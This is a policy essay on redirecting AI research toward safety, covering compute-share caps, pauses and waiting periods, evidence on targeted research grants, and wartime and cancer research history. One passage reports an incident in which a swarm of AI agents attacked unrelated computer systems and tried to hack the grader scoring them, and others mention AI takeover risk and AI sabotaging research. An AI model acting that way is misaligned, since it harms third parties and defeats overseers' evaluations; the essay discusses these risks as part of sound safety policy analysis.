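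Experts agree more widely that the risks are serious. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and the camps disagreed about how important safety work is.

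Suppose that five agendas look equally promising but only one will turn out to matter. Suppose also that progress grows with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort brings twice the progress. If a lab splits its agents evenly, the right agenda gets a fifth of them and makes about 45% of the progress it would have made with all of them. If the lab puts every agent on one agenda, it makes full progress if that agenda is the right one and none otherwise. A manager who chooses at random will be right 20% of the time, but concentrating the effort produces more progress on average only if the manager is right more than about 45% of the time.

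However, a central manager does not have to concentrate the agents on one agenda. The same manager could split them evenly across agendas, or fund one that independent researchers had all neglected. The example is therefore a stronger objection to confident planning than to central planning.

### The planner already inside the lab

Polanyi was describing independent scientists, mostly in universities, and noted that he had "merely set aside" the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories. Automated researchers belong to the part he set aside, because they already work under a central authority, the lab's management. AI research has not come to a standstill under this arrangement, so the strongest version of his claim fails for AI labs.

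His defence of scientists' independence also carries less weight, because an agent has no career to protect, although the people who supervise it do.

A manager who can reassign agents at will still doesn't know which safety problem is ready to be solved. Labs are also worse placed than the helpers in Polanyi's puzzle analogy. Those helpers could all see the puzzle, whereas labs keep many of their methods secret from one another. The helpers had different abilities, but a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which would make them more like helpers who each work alone on a duplicate set of pieces.

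But the knowledge problem matters much more for some decisions than for others. Choosing among safety projects requires detailed knowledge that mostly the people closest to the work have. Deciding how much total compute to give safety research requires less of it. A board or a government could set the total and let researchers divide it, which is close to Mazzucato's recommendation that governments set the goal and leave the method open.

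The argument about interests is stronger inside a lab, because an interested party controls the research agenda from the start, whereas lobbyists first have to capture a public mission. The lab's owners profit from capability research, and competition with other labs pushes them further toward it. Bernal is the better guide here, because if no outsider steers this research, the company will steer it by its own commercial judgement. Polanyi's own standard also counts against the present arrangement, since he wanted funding to follow scientists' opinion, and a lab's management has to consider what customers will buy.

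Polanyi thought central authorities could stop a line of research, as the Soviet Union stopped genetics for twenty-five years, but not direct it. He meant this as a warning, but someone who accepted his argument might conclude that a government has a better chance of limiting capability research than of writing a good agenda for safety research.

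## The view that capability research must be limited first

Supporters of a limit on capability research also argue that extra money and chips for safety will achieve little on their own, because faster capability research leaves less time to use them. In their view, steering AI research means taking resources away from capability work as well as adding them to safety.

### Why adding may not be enough

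The lab in Gan's baseline gives 50% of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety. Suppose it would reach some dangerous capability in two years, and that its total compute and research efficiency stay constant. If one unit of research is 1% of the lab's compute for a year, the lab will have done 10 units of safety research by then. Doubling the safety share with chips taken from customers raises that to 20. If the lab instead leaves safety at 5% and cuts capability research to 15%, it takes nearly seven years to reach the dangerous capability and does 33 units of safety research in that time. Combining the doubled safety share with the cut to capability research raises the total to 67 units.

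Real labs keep adding chips and improving their methods, so a cut would gain much less time than in the example. But the two measures still work well together, because each extra year is more useful when the lab does more safety research in it.

If agents speed up safety and capability research equally, the lab still does the same amount of safety research before the dangerous capability arrives, but people have less time to understand the results, test the systems and pass laws. If agents speed up capability research more, which Cotton-Barratt thinks could well happen for a time, the lab also does less safety research. The case for a limit is therefore strongest if agents are worse at safety research than at capability research, or if much of the necessary work depends on people.

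In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that capabilities have to advance more slowly so that prevention can keep up. His first reason is that AI had progressed much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

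Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to learn much about those risks. Current models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the value of a limit depends on when it begins as well as how long it lasts.

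### Four ways to limit capability research

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, in which Lifland and colleagues describe four options. They would introduce these roughly in order of difficulty: a pause, minimum shares of compute, an age limit on the models that do research, and a ceiling on risk. They recommend choosing either the compute shares or the age limit, but not both.

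The pause would stop companies from improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. That would end capability research, but it would also leave labs no chips for their own safety research. Outside researchers could still study the models as paying customers. Lifland and colleagues treat the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

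Setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would redirect research most directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5% for capability research. In Gan's baseline lab, safety research would grow from a tenth of the size of capability research to five times its size. But Lifland and colleagues assume in their model of the policy that the safety compute would also advance capabilities, as much as another 5% spent on capability research would.

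The publication rule is meant to spare auditors from having to separate safety research from capability research. A lab that did capability work with its safety share would use its own resources and then have to publish the results for its competitors. However, a lab may keep its best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the research less relevant to its real systems. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough that a lab could spend all of it on capabilities without doing much harm, and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

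An age limit would let companies use an AI model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. By itself, this would slow safety and capability research equally. Adding an exemption for safety research would steer automated research toward safety, because companies could use their newest models for safety work but not for capability work. Lifland and colleagues would like such an exemption, but would drop it if it made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

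The age limit allows faster progress than minimum compute shares do while AI is relatively weak, and slower progress once AI is strong. This fits Amodei's point that time is more useful when there are advanced models to study. The limit would also postpone when AI systems become able to sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims.

A ceiling on risk leaves more to judgement. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company's work was to end in disaster, and the government would require companies to stay below a limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. They admit that this is enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They chose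 1% because they think a full-speed race might carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that the United States might reduce this to around 40% while staying ahead of China.

Such a ceiling could change the direction of capability research. A company would gain from using a design that was ten times less efficient but safer, and could keep advancing where it had good evidence of safety. Safer designs would then have some of the commercial advantage that they would otherwise need a subsidy to get. But the rule rewards low risk in the near future, so it may do little for alignment research that takes years to produce results. Companies would also press the assessors to call their systems safe.

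In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the ceiling would be the best of the four if governments ran it well. One reason was that a constant share of compute adds most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when the time is least useful.

### A cap of 15%

By November the AI Futures Project was emphasising a simpler rule, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. Dean and Larsen propose this cap alongside audited compute accounts. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

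One plan for limiting capability research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Its proposed agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026).

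The cap requires labs to do less capability research, but it doesn't require any particular work in its place. Dean and Larsen give an example with a slightly looser limit, in which capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Non-capability research and the classifiers that check for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. In the example, every active use other than capability research grows by the same factor, about 2.7.

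The ratio of non-capability research to capability research would still rise from one sixteenth to more than half, but mostly because capability research would shrink. A company that obeyed the cap could also give all the freed chips to customers and do no more safety research than before. The August proposal is better suited to steering research toward safety because it sets a separate minimum for safety research.

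### Amodei's waiting period

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a milder plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Legislation would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Governments could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

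The part of his plan most relevant to steering research is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. As he words the rule, the company could still use the new model for safety research and offer it to customers, but it would not have to use it for safety.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, it has also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety. The staff transfer is the clearest change of direction among these measures because it adds people to safety research whether or not capability research slows down.

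The AI Futures Project replied that the plan is a step in the right direction but much too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the assessments, testing and evaluators. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In his model, Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

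Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that the plan would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's figures. Neither estimate measures how much safety research the newest agents could do during the wait, which matters most for steering.

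The numbers reflect a disagreement between Amodei and Lifland about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China, and so requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

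### Rivals abroad

The usual objection to limits in one country is that another will overtake it. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in raw capability. But Chinese companies owe much of their progress to training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in the United States, so slower American progress would slow them too. Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely. They add that American labs cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so China could soon obtain any capabilities the labs gained by racing ahead.

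This is a good answer for a temporary limit, but a weaker one for the many years that Lifland considers necessary. Even a one-year delay could use up much of the lead, which is why Lifland's group wants an international deal. Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means, including controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

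### Customers and competitors

Limits on capability research could also deprive people of useful services by delaying better models. In the short run, a cap would make more services available, because it would free scarce chips to serve customers. But the delay could be serious, since IFP warns that slowing AI could delay new cures, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. That is why IFP's proposal takes effect only above a risk threshold.

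Amodei's plan also made some critics suspicious of his motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that an established lab will help write rules that its competitors cannot meet. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related objection from the other side of politics. He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

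Some details count against the charge. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly trying to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Still, mandatory assessments and testing cost a small lab proportionally more than a large one, and officials with the power to block a model could use that power to favour a company they liked.

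Compute shares leave less room for favouritism, because the same percentages apply to every company and auditors can count chips more easily than they can judge risk. But they are not neutral, because 15% of the largest lab's compute is more than 15% of anyone else's, so a cap would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking.

### What counts as pacing

Sacks's views are closer to those of the supporters of limits than his criticism suggests. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) notes that he is sceptical about AI that improves itself and would like more compute to go to making good products and less to a process that might be uncontrollable. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might make a similar shift. Both ideas resemble a voluntary version of the cap, although neither man's main concern seems to be safety research.

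Leicht complains more broadly that nobody knows what pacing means, so opponents attack policies that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits their policies would not bring. He distinguishes three kinds of pacing: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. Input limits are easy to measure, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He would combine all three in sequence.

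He also points out that a person can support pacing without supporting any new safety requirements, simply to give society time to react. This distinction matters for steering because a policy can slow AI considerably without increasing safety research's small share of the work, and a safety minimum can increase that share before any limit on capability research takes effect. Lifland and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether aggressive limits should begin yet, but they recommend testing a safety minimum of 5–20% now, so their advice does not require limiting capability research first.

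## What targeted grants do to scientists' choice of problems

The clean-energy model left out the switching costs that scientists face, so a funder probably has to offer more than the model implies. The best evidence on how much more comes from requests for applications (RFAs), in which a funder picks a topic, sets money aside for it and invites proposals.

### The price of a small change of topic

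The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, runs two kinds of grant competition. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything that might improve health. In competitions run through a request for applications (RFA), they have to stay within a topic the agency has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used scientists' responses to RFAs to estimate how much it costs to get them to change research topics.

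The agency's RFAs are a fair comparison for a call on AI safety, because many cover subjects that scientists were not choosing on their own. Staff told Myers that they write RFAs to fill gaps in what the agency funds. Thomas Insel, who directed its mental health institute, said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

To measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier papers, Myers used the method by which PubMed, the US government's database of medical papers, finds related articles. It scores the similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, as

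*S* = Σ *λ*(*a*) × *λ*(*b*) ÷ *f*,

where the sum runs over every topic the documents might mention. For each topic, *f* is how common it is across all documents, and *λ* rises with the number of times it comes up in the document in question. Other things equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score. Two papers that both mention cells may have little in common, but two that keep mentioning dengue fever are probably about the same disease.

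Myers then used about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call to study what made scientists apply. The average chance of applying was about 1 in 1,800. In one version of his estimates, a call one standard deviation closer to the scientist's past work raised the chance to about 1 in 440, while a budget one standard deviation larger raised it to only about 1 in 1,040. Similarity thus raised the chance by about four times as much as money did, and by three to six times as much in other versions. These estimates correct for the extra competitors that big budgets attract, which would otherwise make scientists look even less interested in money than they are.

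Most of the effect of targeted grants comes from the few scientists already very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. With about 140,000 potential applicants, a typical call probably drew mainly on the nearest 1,400 or so.

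Myers estimates that a scientist would want about four times as much expected funding (the amount weighted by the chance of winning it) to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. His example is a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. An average next project would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a project one standard deviation closer would be a dengue vaccine, also tested in monkeys. The scientist would want about four times the expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue, even though the two projects look nearly the same to an outsider. In his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected money changes the similarity of the work by about 1%.

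Changing topics is hard for scientists partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and partly because they have specialised knowledge and like their own subjects. AI agents may avoid much of this difficulty, but a human research leader who has spent ten years on one kind of model would not.

The estimate could be too high. If scientists avoid the agency's neglected topics because they find them dull or unpromising, the calculation treats that reluctance as difficulty in switching topics. But there is other evidence that switching is hard. If it took no effort, scientists would crowd into RFAs until these paid no better than open grants. Yet when Myers compared awards to the same scientist, the RFA award was about 22% larger in its first year and about 12% larger over its whole life. Those premiums are far below a fourfold increase, presumably because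 most applicants already work on similar topics.

Paying this premium may still be worthwhile. Myers finds that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. In his data, RFA applicants and applicants for open grants had both published about 17 papers as first or last author before applying, but afterwards the RFA applicants published 10.3 on average and the others 9.0. These raw averages include people who didn't win a grant, but his adjusted estimates also suggest that an RFA grant produces at least as many papers as an open one. He found no clear difference in the standing of the journals. These results make waste seem less likely, although a count of papers can't show whether anyone made progress on the neglected problem.

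### When the losers move as well

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied calls on specific topics from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They compared scientists who won grants, rejected applicants, and similar scientists in the same fields who never applied. Grant studies usually compare winners with people who got nothing, without looking separately at those who applied and failed. Mancuso and Broström measured how closely the topics of each person's research matched those of the call, before and after it.

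Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose applicants' similarity to a call rises from 20 before it to 26 afterwards, while non-applicants' rises from 20 to 22. The field as a whole drifted 2 points toward the topic, so only the other 4 points of the applicants' rise could be due to the call. In the Swedish data, applicants did move toward the topic more than non-applicants. But applicants who won grants and those who did not moved at a similar rate, and differences in how much they published afterwards did not explain the similarity.

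The call for proposals may therefore influence scientists' choice of problems more than the money does. Someone who writes a serious proposal has to read the literature, find collaborators and plan experiments, and by then they have done much of the work of switching topics. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, found from survey data that scientists who spend more time raising money do not spend significantly less time on research, which suggests that writing proposals is partly research itself. Scientists can also reuse a losing proposal, for instance by revising one that lost an NIH RFA and entering it in an open competition.

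If this is right, steering is much cheaper than the fourfold price suggests. If a foundation funds one in ten applicants and all ten move to its topic, it redirects ten people for the price of one grant. It still has to award that grant, because the chance of winning is presumably why people apply.

However, the applicants may already have planned to work on the topic. A scientist who has decided to work on batteries will apply to a call on batteries, but would have published on them without the call. Matching scientists by their past papers can't fully solve this, because those papers don't show unpublished plans. Comparing winners with rejected applicants doesn't solve it either, since both groups chose to apply. Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the scheme's effect from this kind of selection. Rejected applicants may also have found money for the same topic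 elsewhere, in which case funding still mattered but came from another source.

The Swedish result is strong evidence against the idea that winning this particular grant leads scientists to change problems, and weaker evidence that the call for proposals does.

### Energy grants and newcomers

Most of the research on this question concerns medicine, where laboratories are expensive and careers specialised. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) studies clean energy instead. It matches scientists who had grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with similar scientists as controls, and compares the text of their publications with the topics of the grants.

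After scientists received the grants, their research moved closer to the grant topic than the controls' research did. The shift was largest under the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an energy department agency that tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. General calls for proposals from the NSF's traditional directorates produced a smaller shift.

ARPA-E is a small agency. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that its budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million a year, and that it has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, or roughly $2.5 million each. Its programme directors have unusual freedom to choose topics, but they have to show that a topic is worth exploring, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *ARPA-E Funding Certainty Matters*. This partly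 answers Polanyi's objection to planners, because the directors have to find out whether a problem is ready before spending money on it.

The agency's methods don't explain the whole shift. A scientist who already works on solar cells can't move much closer to solar cells, so any programme that recruits from other fields will show more movement than one that funds scientists already in the field. Popp and colleagues also compare funded scientists with matched controls rather than with rejected applicants. If energy scientists behave like the Swedish ones, some of the applicants ARPA-E rejected also moved, and the grant had less effect than the comparison suggests.

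### New words for the same work

A scientist can also win a targeted grant by relabelling, which means describing the same work in new words. For example, a laboratory that studies bacterial films on catheters might respond to an NIH call on the human microbiome by adding "microbiota" and "metagenomics" to its next few abstracts without changing a single experiment. A similarity measure like the one in PubMed would record a change of direction. It would also exaggerate the change, because it gives the most weight to rare terms, and the vocabulary of a new call is often rare at first.

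Software that classifies text by subject can make this kind of mistake even when no one is trying to fool it. Myers ran the abstract of his own paper through the National Library of Medicine's indexing program, and one of the subjects it returned was "Elasticity", which in that index refers to how materials stretch and recover.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how common relabelling is in grant-funded science. The closest evidence comes from RoRI, an institute that studies how research works. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compared scientists in Norway and Switzerland who had targeted grants with those who had open ones, using everything they published before, during and after the grant. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a distinctive topic, but the same scientists' output as a whole changed much less, and about as much as it changed under open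 grants. RoRI found no clear evidence that targeted funding led to larger or more sudden shifts than open funding did.

Some of this may be relabelling. A scientist with several grants and several unfinished papers can credit each paper to whichever grant it suits, so a funder who reads only the papers that mention its own grant will see the work it wanted, even if the grant didn't prompt it. But the scientist may also have carried out the new project alongside their other work. That would satisfy a funder who wanted one project done, but not one who hoped to change the scientist's career.

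Relabelling would distort the three grant studies in different ways:

- It makes Myers's price look too low. Scientists whose work is close to a call in substance but distant in vocabulary can apply cheaply, and the data then show them crossing a large distance for little money. His conclusion that switching is expensive survives this problem, and if anything becomes stronger.
- It could account for part of the Swedish result. Winners and losers had both just written a proposal in the language of the call, and both may have gone on using that language in their papers.
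- It could inflate the shifts in energy research, since controls who never applied had less reason to pick up the new terms.

One way to reduce the problem is to classify papers by what they cite. Authors can add a few fashionable references, but it is harder to disguise the whole literature that an experiment builds on. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, grouped papers into topics through their citations and matched British scientists who had thematic grants with others who had open ones, 10,475 people in all. The scientists with thematic grants changed topic more than the others, but when the money ran out, both groups tended to return to their earlier topics.

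### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Applicants appear responsive to targeted grants when compared with people who never applied, as in the Swedish and American energy data. They appear much less responsive when compared with people who also wrote a proposal or won a grant. The British and Norwegian–Swiss studies are harder to reconcile, because both compare targeted grants with open ones and only the British study finds a difference. RoRI points out that funders use the word "targeted" for programmes with very different aims and designs, which may fully explain the conflicting results.

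The cost of redirecting scientists also depends on how far they have to move from their current topics. The fourfold price applies to moving a scientist a full standard deviation, whereas the other studies follow people who chose to apply, most of whom were probably already working on something close to the topic. A small programme can therefore recruit volunteers at close to the ordinary price, but a large one will run out of them and have to pay people to move from more distant topics. Myers cautions that his results hold for RFAs at the scale the NIH was using, and a plan to give safety a third of all research spending would be far outside that range. The Covid-19 pandemic moved many scientists a long way at once, but that was a response to an emergency, which funders can't create.

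Which researchers answer a call for proposals matters even more for AI safety than for medicine. The Sloan Foundation, which paid for the energy study, wanted to know whether established researchers would answer a new call and abandon their old subjects. A health agency loses something when a researcher abandons a subject. In AI safety, the move brings a second benefit if the researcher leaves capability work, but most of the gain disappears if they leave another safety problem. Calls mostly attract researchers already working on closely related subjects, so a call on AI safety would by default attract people who already work on it. A funder would have to look for outsiders deliberately, as ARPA-E does, and accept that they cost more.

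A call also has to be specific enough to exclude the work scientists are already doing. In 2016–17 Congress asked for research on the Zika virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens". That call covered many emerging viruses and drug-resistant microbes, so plenty of scientists could apply without working on Zika. General calls may do little to change what scientists work on for the same reason, and they leave the most room for relabelling existing work. A call for "trustworthy AI" would have this weakness, because a company could submit work on making its chatbot more accurate.

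Narrow calls can cost more, since fewer researchers work close to the topic and the rest want more money. They are also worse than broad calls if the funder has picked the wrong problem. Still, for a funder who wants to change what people work on, the evidence favours narrow calls that recruit from neighbouring fields. That evidence is limited because ARPA-E differs from the NSF in several ways, so nobody can say how much of its larger effect comes from specific topics and how much from seeking out newcomers.

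How long the change lasts is also unsettled. Myers reports that the redirections he measured persisted, and his data follow scientists for five years after the award decision. Madsen and Nielsen found that British scientists tended to drift back to their earlier problems. One possible reason for persistence is that a biologist who has bought new equipment and trained students to use it would find it hard to switch again, which helps the funder. Because the change may not last, a funder should probably still budget for renewals.

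### A study that would settle it

A funder could answer most of these questions by making some of its decisions at random. It might list 60 neglected topics and issue calls for proposals on 30 of them, chosen at random. Comparing those 30 with the rest would show how calls affect a field, because scientists who already planned to move would be equally common in both groups. The funder would then hold a lottery among the proposals that reviewers judged good enough, so any later difference between winners and losers would be due to the grant. Randomly varying the size of the awards would show how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, and writing some calls narrowly and others broadly would test how much specificity matters.

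Randomising scientists would be less practical than randomising topics. At the average rate in Myers's data, telling 10,000 randomly chosen scientists about a call would produce five or six applications.

Measuring the outcome would need as much care as running the lottery. Specialists who did not know who had applied for what would read descriptions of the experiments, with the call's vocabulary removed, and judge whether the work itself had changed. They would need to see all of each scientist's papers, including those that don't credit the grant, for at least five years after the money ended. They would also record which subjects the scientists had dropped.

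If scientists who lost the lottery still changed their research as much as the winners did, and specialists agreed that the experiments were new, a funder could redirect more scientists with the same budget by issuing more calls and awarding fewer grants in each. Prizes work in a similar way, drawing in many teams and paying one. If only the winners changed their research, the funder would have to pay for every scientist it wanted to redirect, and the fourfold price would be a serious obstacle to any large programme.

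## Fields that were redirected, and fields that were not

Grant programmes like those of the NIH move fairly small numbers of scientists to topics close to their own. Devoting a third of AI research to safety would mean redirecting much more of a field at once, and the best evidence on shifts of that size comes from history. This section covers five cases: American research during the Second World War, the war on cancer, the move toward cleaner car engines, the response to COVID-19, and AI's own turn to deep learning. In each case, it matters who paid and how much of the field's resources they controlled, whether the necessary knowledge already existed, and whether people could tell when they had succeeded. It also matters whether the quality of the work suffered and whether the change lasted.

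### American science goes to war

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a proposal to put civilian scientists to work on new weapons. The agency that grew out of it, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), also took on military medicine in 1941. In all, it spent $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts, according to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022). By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the agency's research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

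Most of the leading physicists had joined by the autumn of 1941, presumably because they expected a war and wanted to help win it. Money alone doesn't explain why they joined, since the agency's budget for the financial year that ended that summer was only $6.2 million, about 1% of what it eventually spent. Companies were harder to persuade. Several refused to sign contracts until the agency gave them first rights to patent what they invented.

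Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war, so he favoured the atomic bomb over advanced rockets, which he thought would come too late. Within that limit he left many decisions to others. He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the agency's specialist sections, where scientists met officers who knew the problem in the field. A typical contract specified a problem and a deadline but not a method, and where nobody knew which approach would work, the agency often paid for several. This is close to what Mazzucato recommends, and it is hard to reconcile with Polanyi's claim that nobody can shape the advance of science from outside.

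But the agency mostly applied knowledge that already existed. Its radar programme depended on the cavity magnetron, which British scientists brought to the United States in 1940. Its malaria researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, and helped produce chloroquine, a major drug after the war. Yet the drug that protected soldiers during the war was atabrine, which was on sale before it began. The main exception was nuclear fission, where the agency paid for fundamental research because the possible benefit was so large.

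The agency could also find out quickly whether a device worked. Military liaison officers followed each project and arranged field tests, so the forces that had asked for a device tested it themselves. The MIT laboratory that developed radar sent its own scientists to help the forces use it.

The effects outlasted the war. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of another study by Gross and Sampat, reports that by 1970, US patenting in the technologies the agency had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. In the counties and technologies that had received the most money, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level when the war ended, and then grew for decades.

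Gross and Sampat's preliminary explanation in *Crisis Innovation* (2022) is that local clusters of skilled people, universities and companies sustained themselves. The long growth doesn't appear to depend on how much government-funded patenting an area had after the war. If they are right, a funder might be able to pay once and leave. However, the growth was concentrated in counties that had already been patenting heavily in the same technologies, and the military remained an important customer for radar and electronics. Britain and France are also imperfect comparisons, because the war did far more damage to their economies.

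The effort also had drawbacks. Researchers set aside fundamental questions to work on urgent ones, and the government kept many inventions secret. At the height of the war, secrecy orders covered more than half of new patent applications in some sensitive fields, and up to 90% in others. Gross found that these orders made it harder for later inventors to build on the work and led some companies to stop patenting in those fields.

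### The war on cancer

After the war, the NIH deliberately did the opposite and funded research that scientists proposed themselves. Its budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. By then some of its supporters had become frustrated with its focus on basic science. Sampat recounts in *Taking Stock* that this frustration led the campaigner Mary Lasker and her allies to try to separate the National Cancer Institute from the NIH. The National Cancer Act of 1971 left the institute inside the NIH but gave it more independence and much more money. Its annual budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $815 million in 1977.

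Some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, which the American Cancer Society attributes to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The money clearly changed what people studied, because it paid for much more cancer research, but that research did not produce cures on schedule.

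One reason is that scientists in 1971 did not understand what makes a cell cancerous. Researchers did not find the first cancer-causing genes that derive from normal human and animal genes until later that decade, and drugs aimed at specific genetic faults mostly arrived from the late 1990s onward. An official review of the NIH had warned in 1955 that success with a new weapon "can come by plan and design", whereas success against a disease may depend on an accidental discovery by someone working alone. Penicillin was a mixed case, since Alexander Fleming found it by accident and the wartime programme organised its mass production.

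Progress against cancer was also slow to measure. A navy can learn within days whether a radar set detects submarines, but it can take years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life, and longer to see a change in national death rates. In the meantime, managers had to judge projects by other signs, such as whether a tumour shrank.

Quality is harder to assess. Before 1971, the cancer institute was already using contracts to pursue specific problems, including a search for chemotherapy drugs. A 1965 review found the quality of the NIH's contract research "considerably more variable" than that of ordinary grants. But the reviewers were judging practical work by the standards of basic science, so the finding may partly reflect their tastes. Newer evidence is more favorable to targeted research. Sampat reports that he and two colleagues found no systematic difference in how often grants from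 targeted calls and other grants led to patents.

Medical research money also has effects outside its target. Sampat describes one estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more patents by private companies, with roughly half of that effect in diseases outside the funding institute's main area. In medicine this is welcome, because a discovery about cancer can also help people with another disease. In AI safety, the equivalent might be safety research that also advances AI capabilities, which a safety funder may not want.

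### Car engines and the price of fuel

Governments taxed fuel at different rates, so researchers could study how carmakers responded to higher fuel prices when nobody had directed them to work on electric motors. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) compared "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, with "dirty" patents, for internal combustion engines. The study is based on the clean-energy model, in which research goes where past research has made it profitable.

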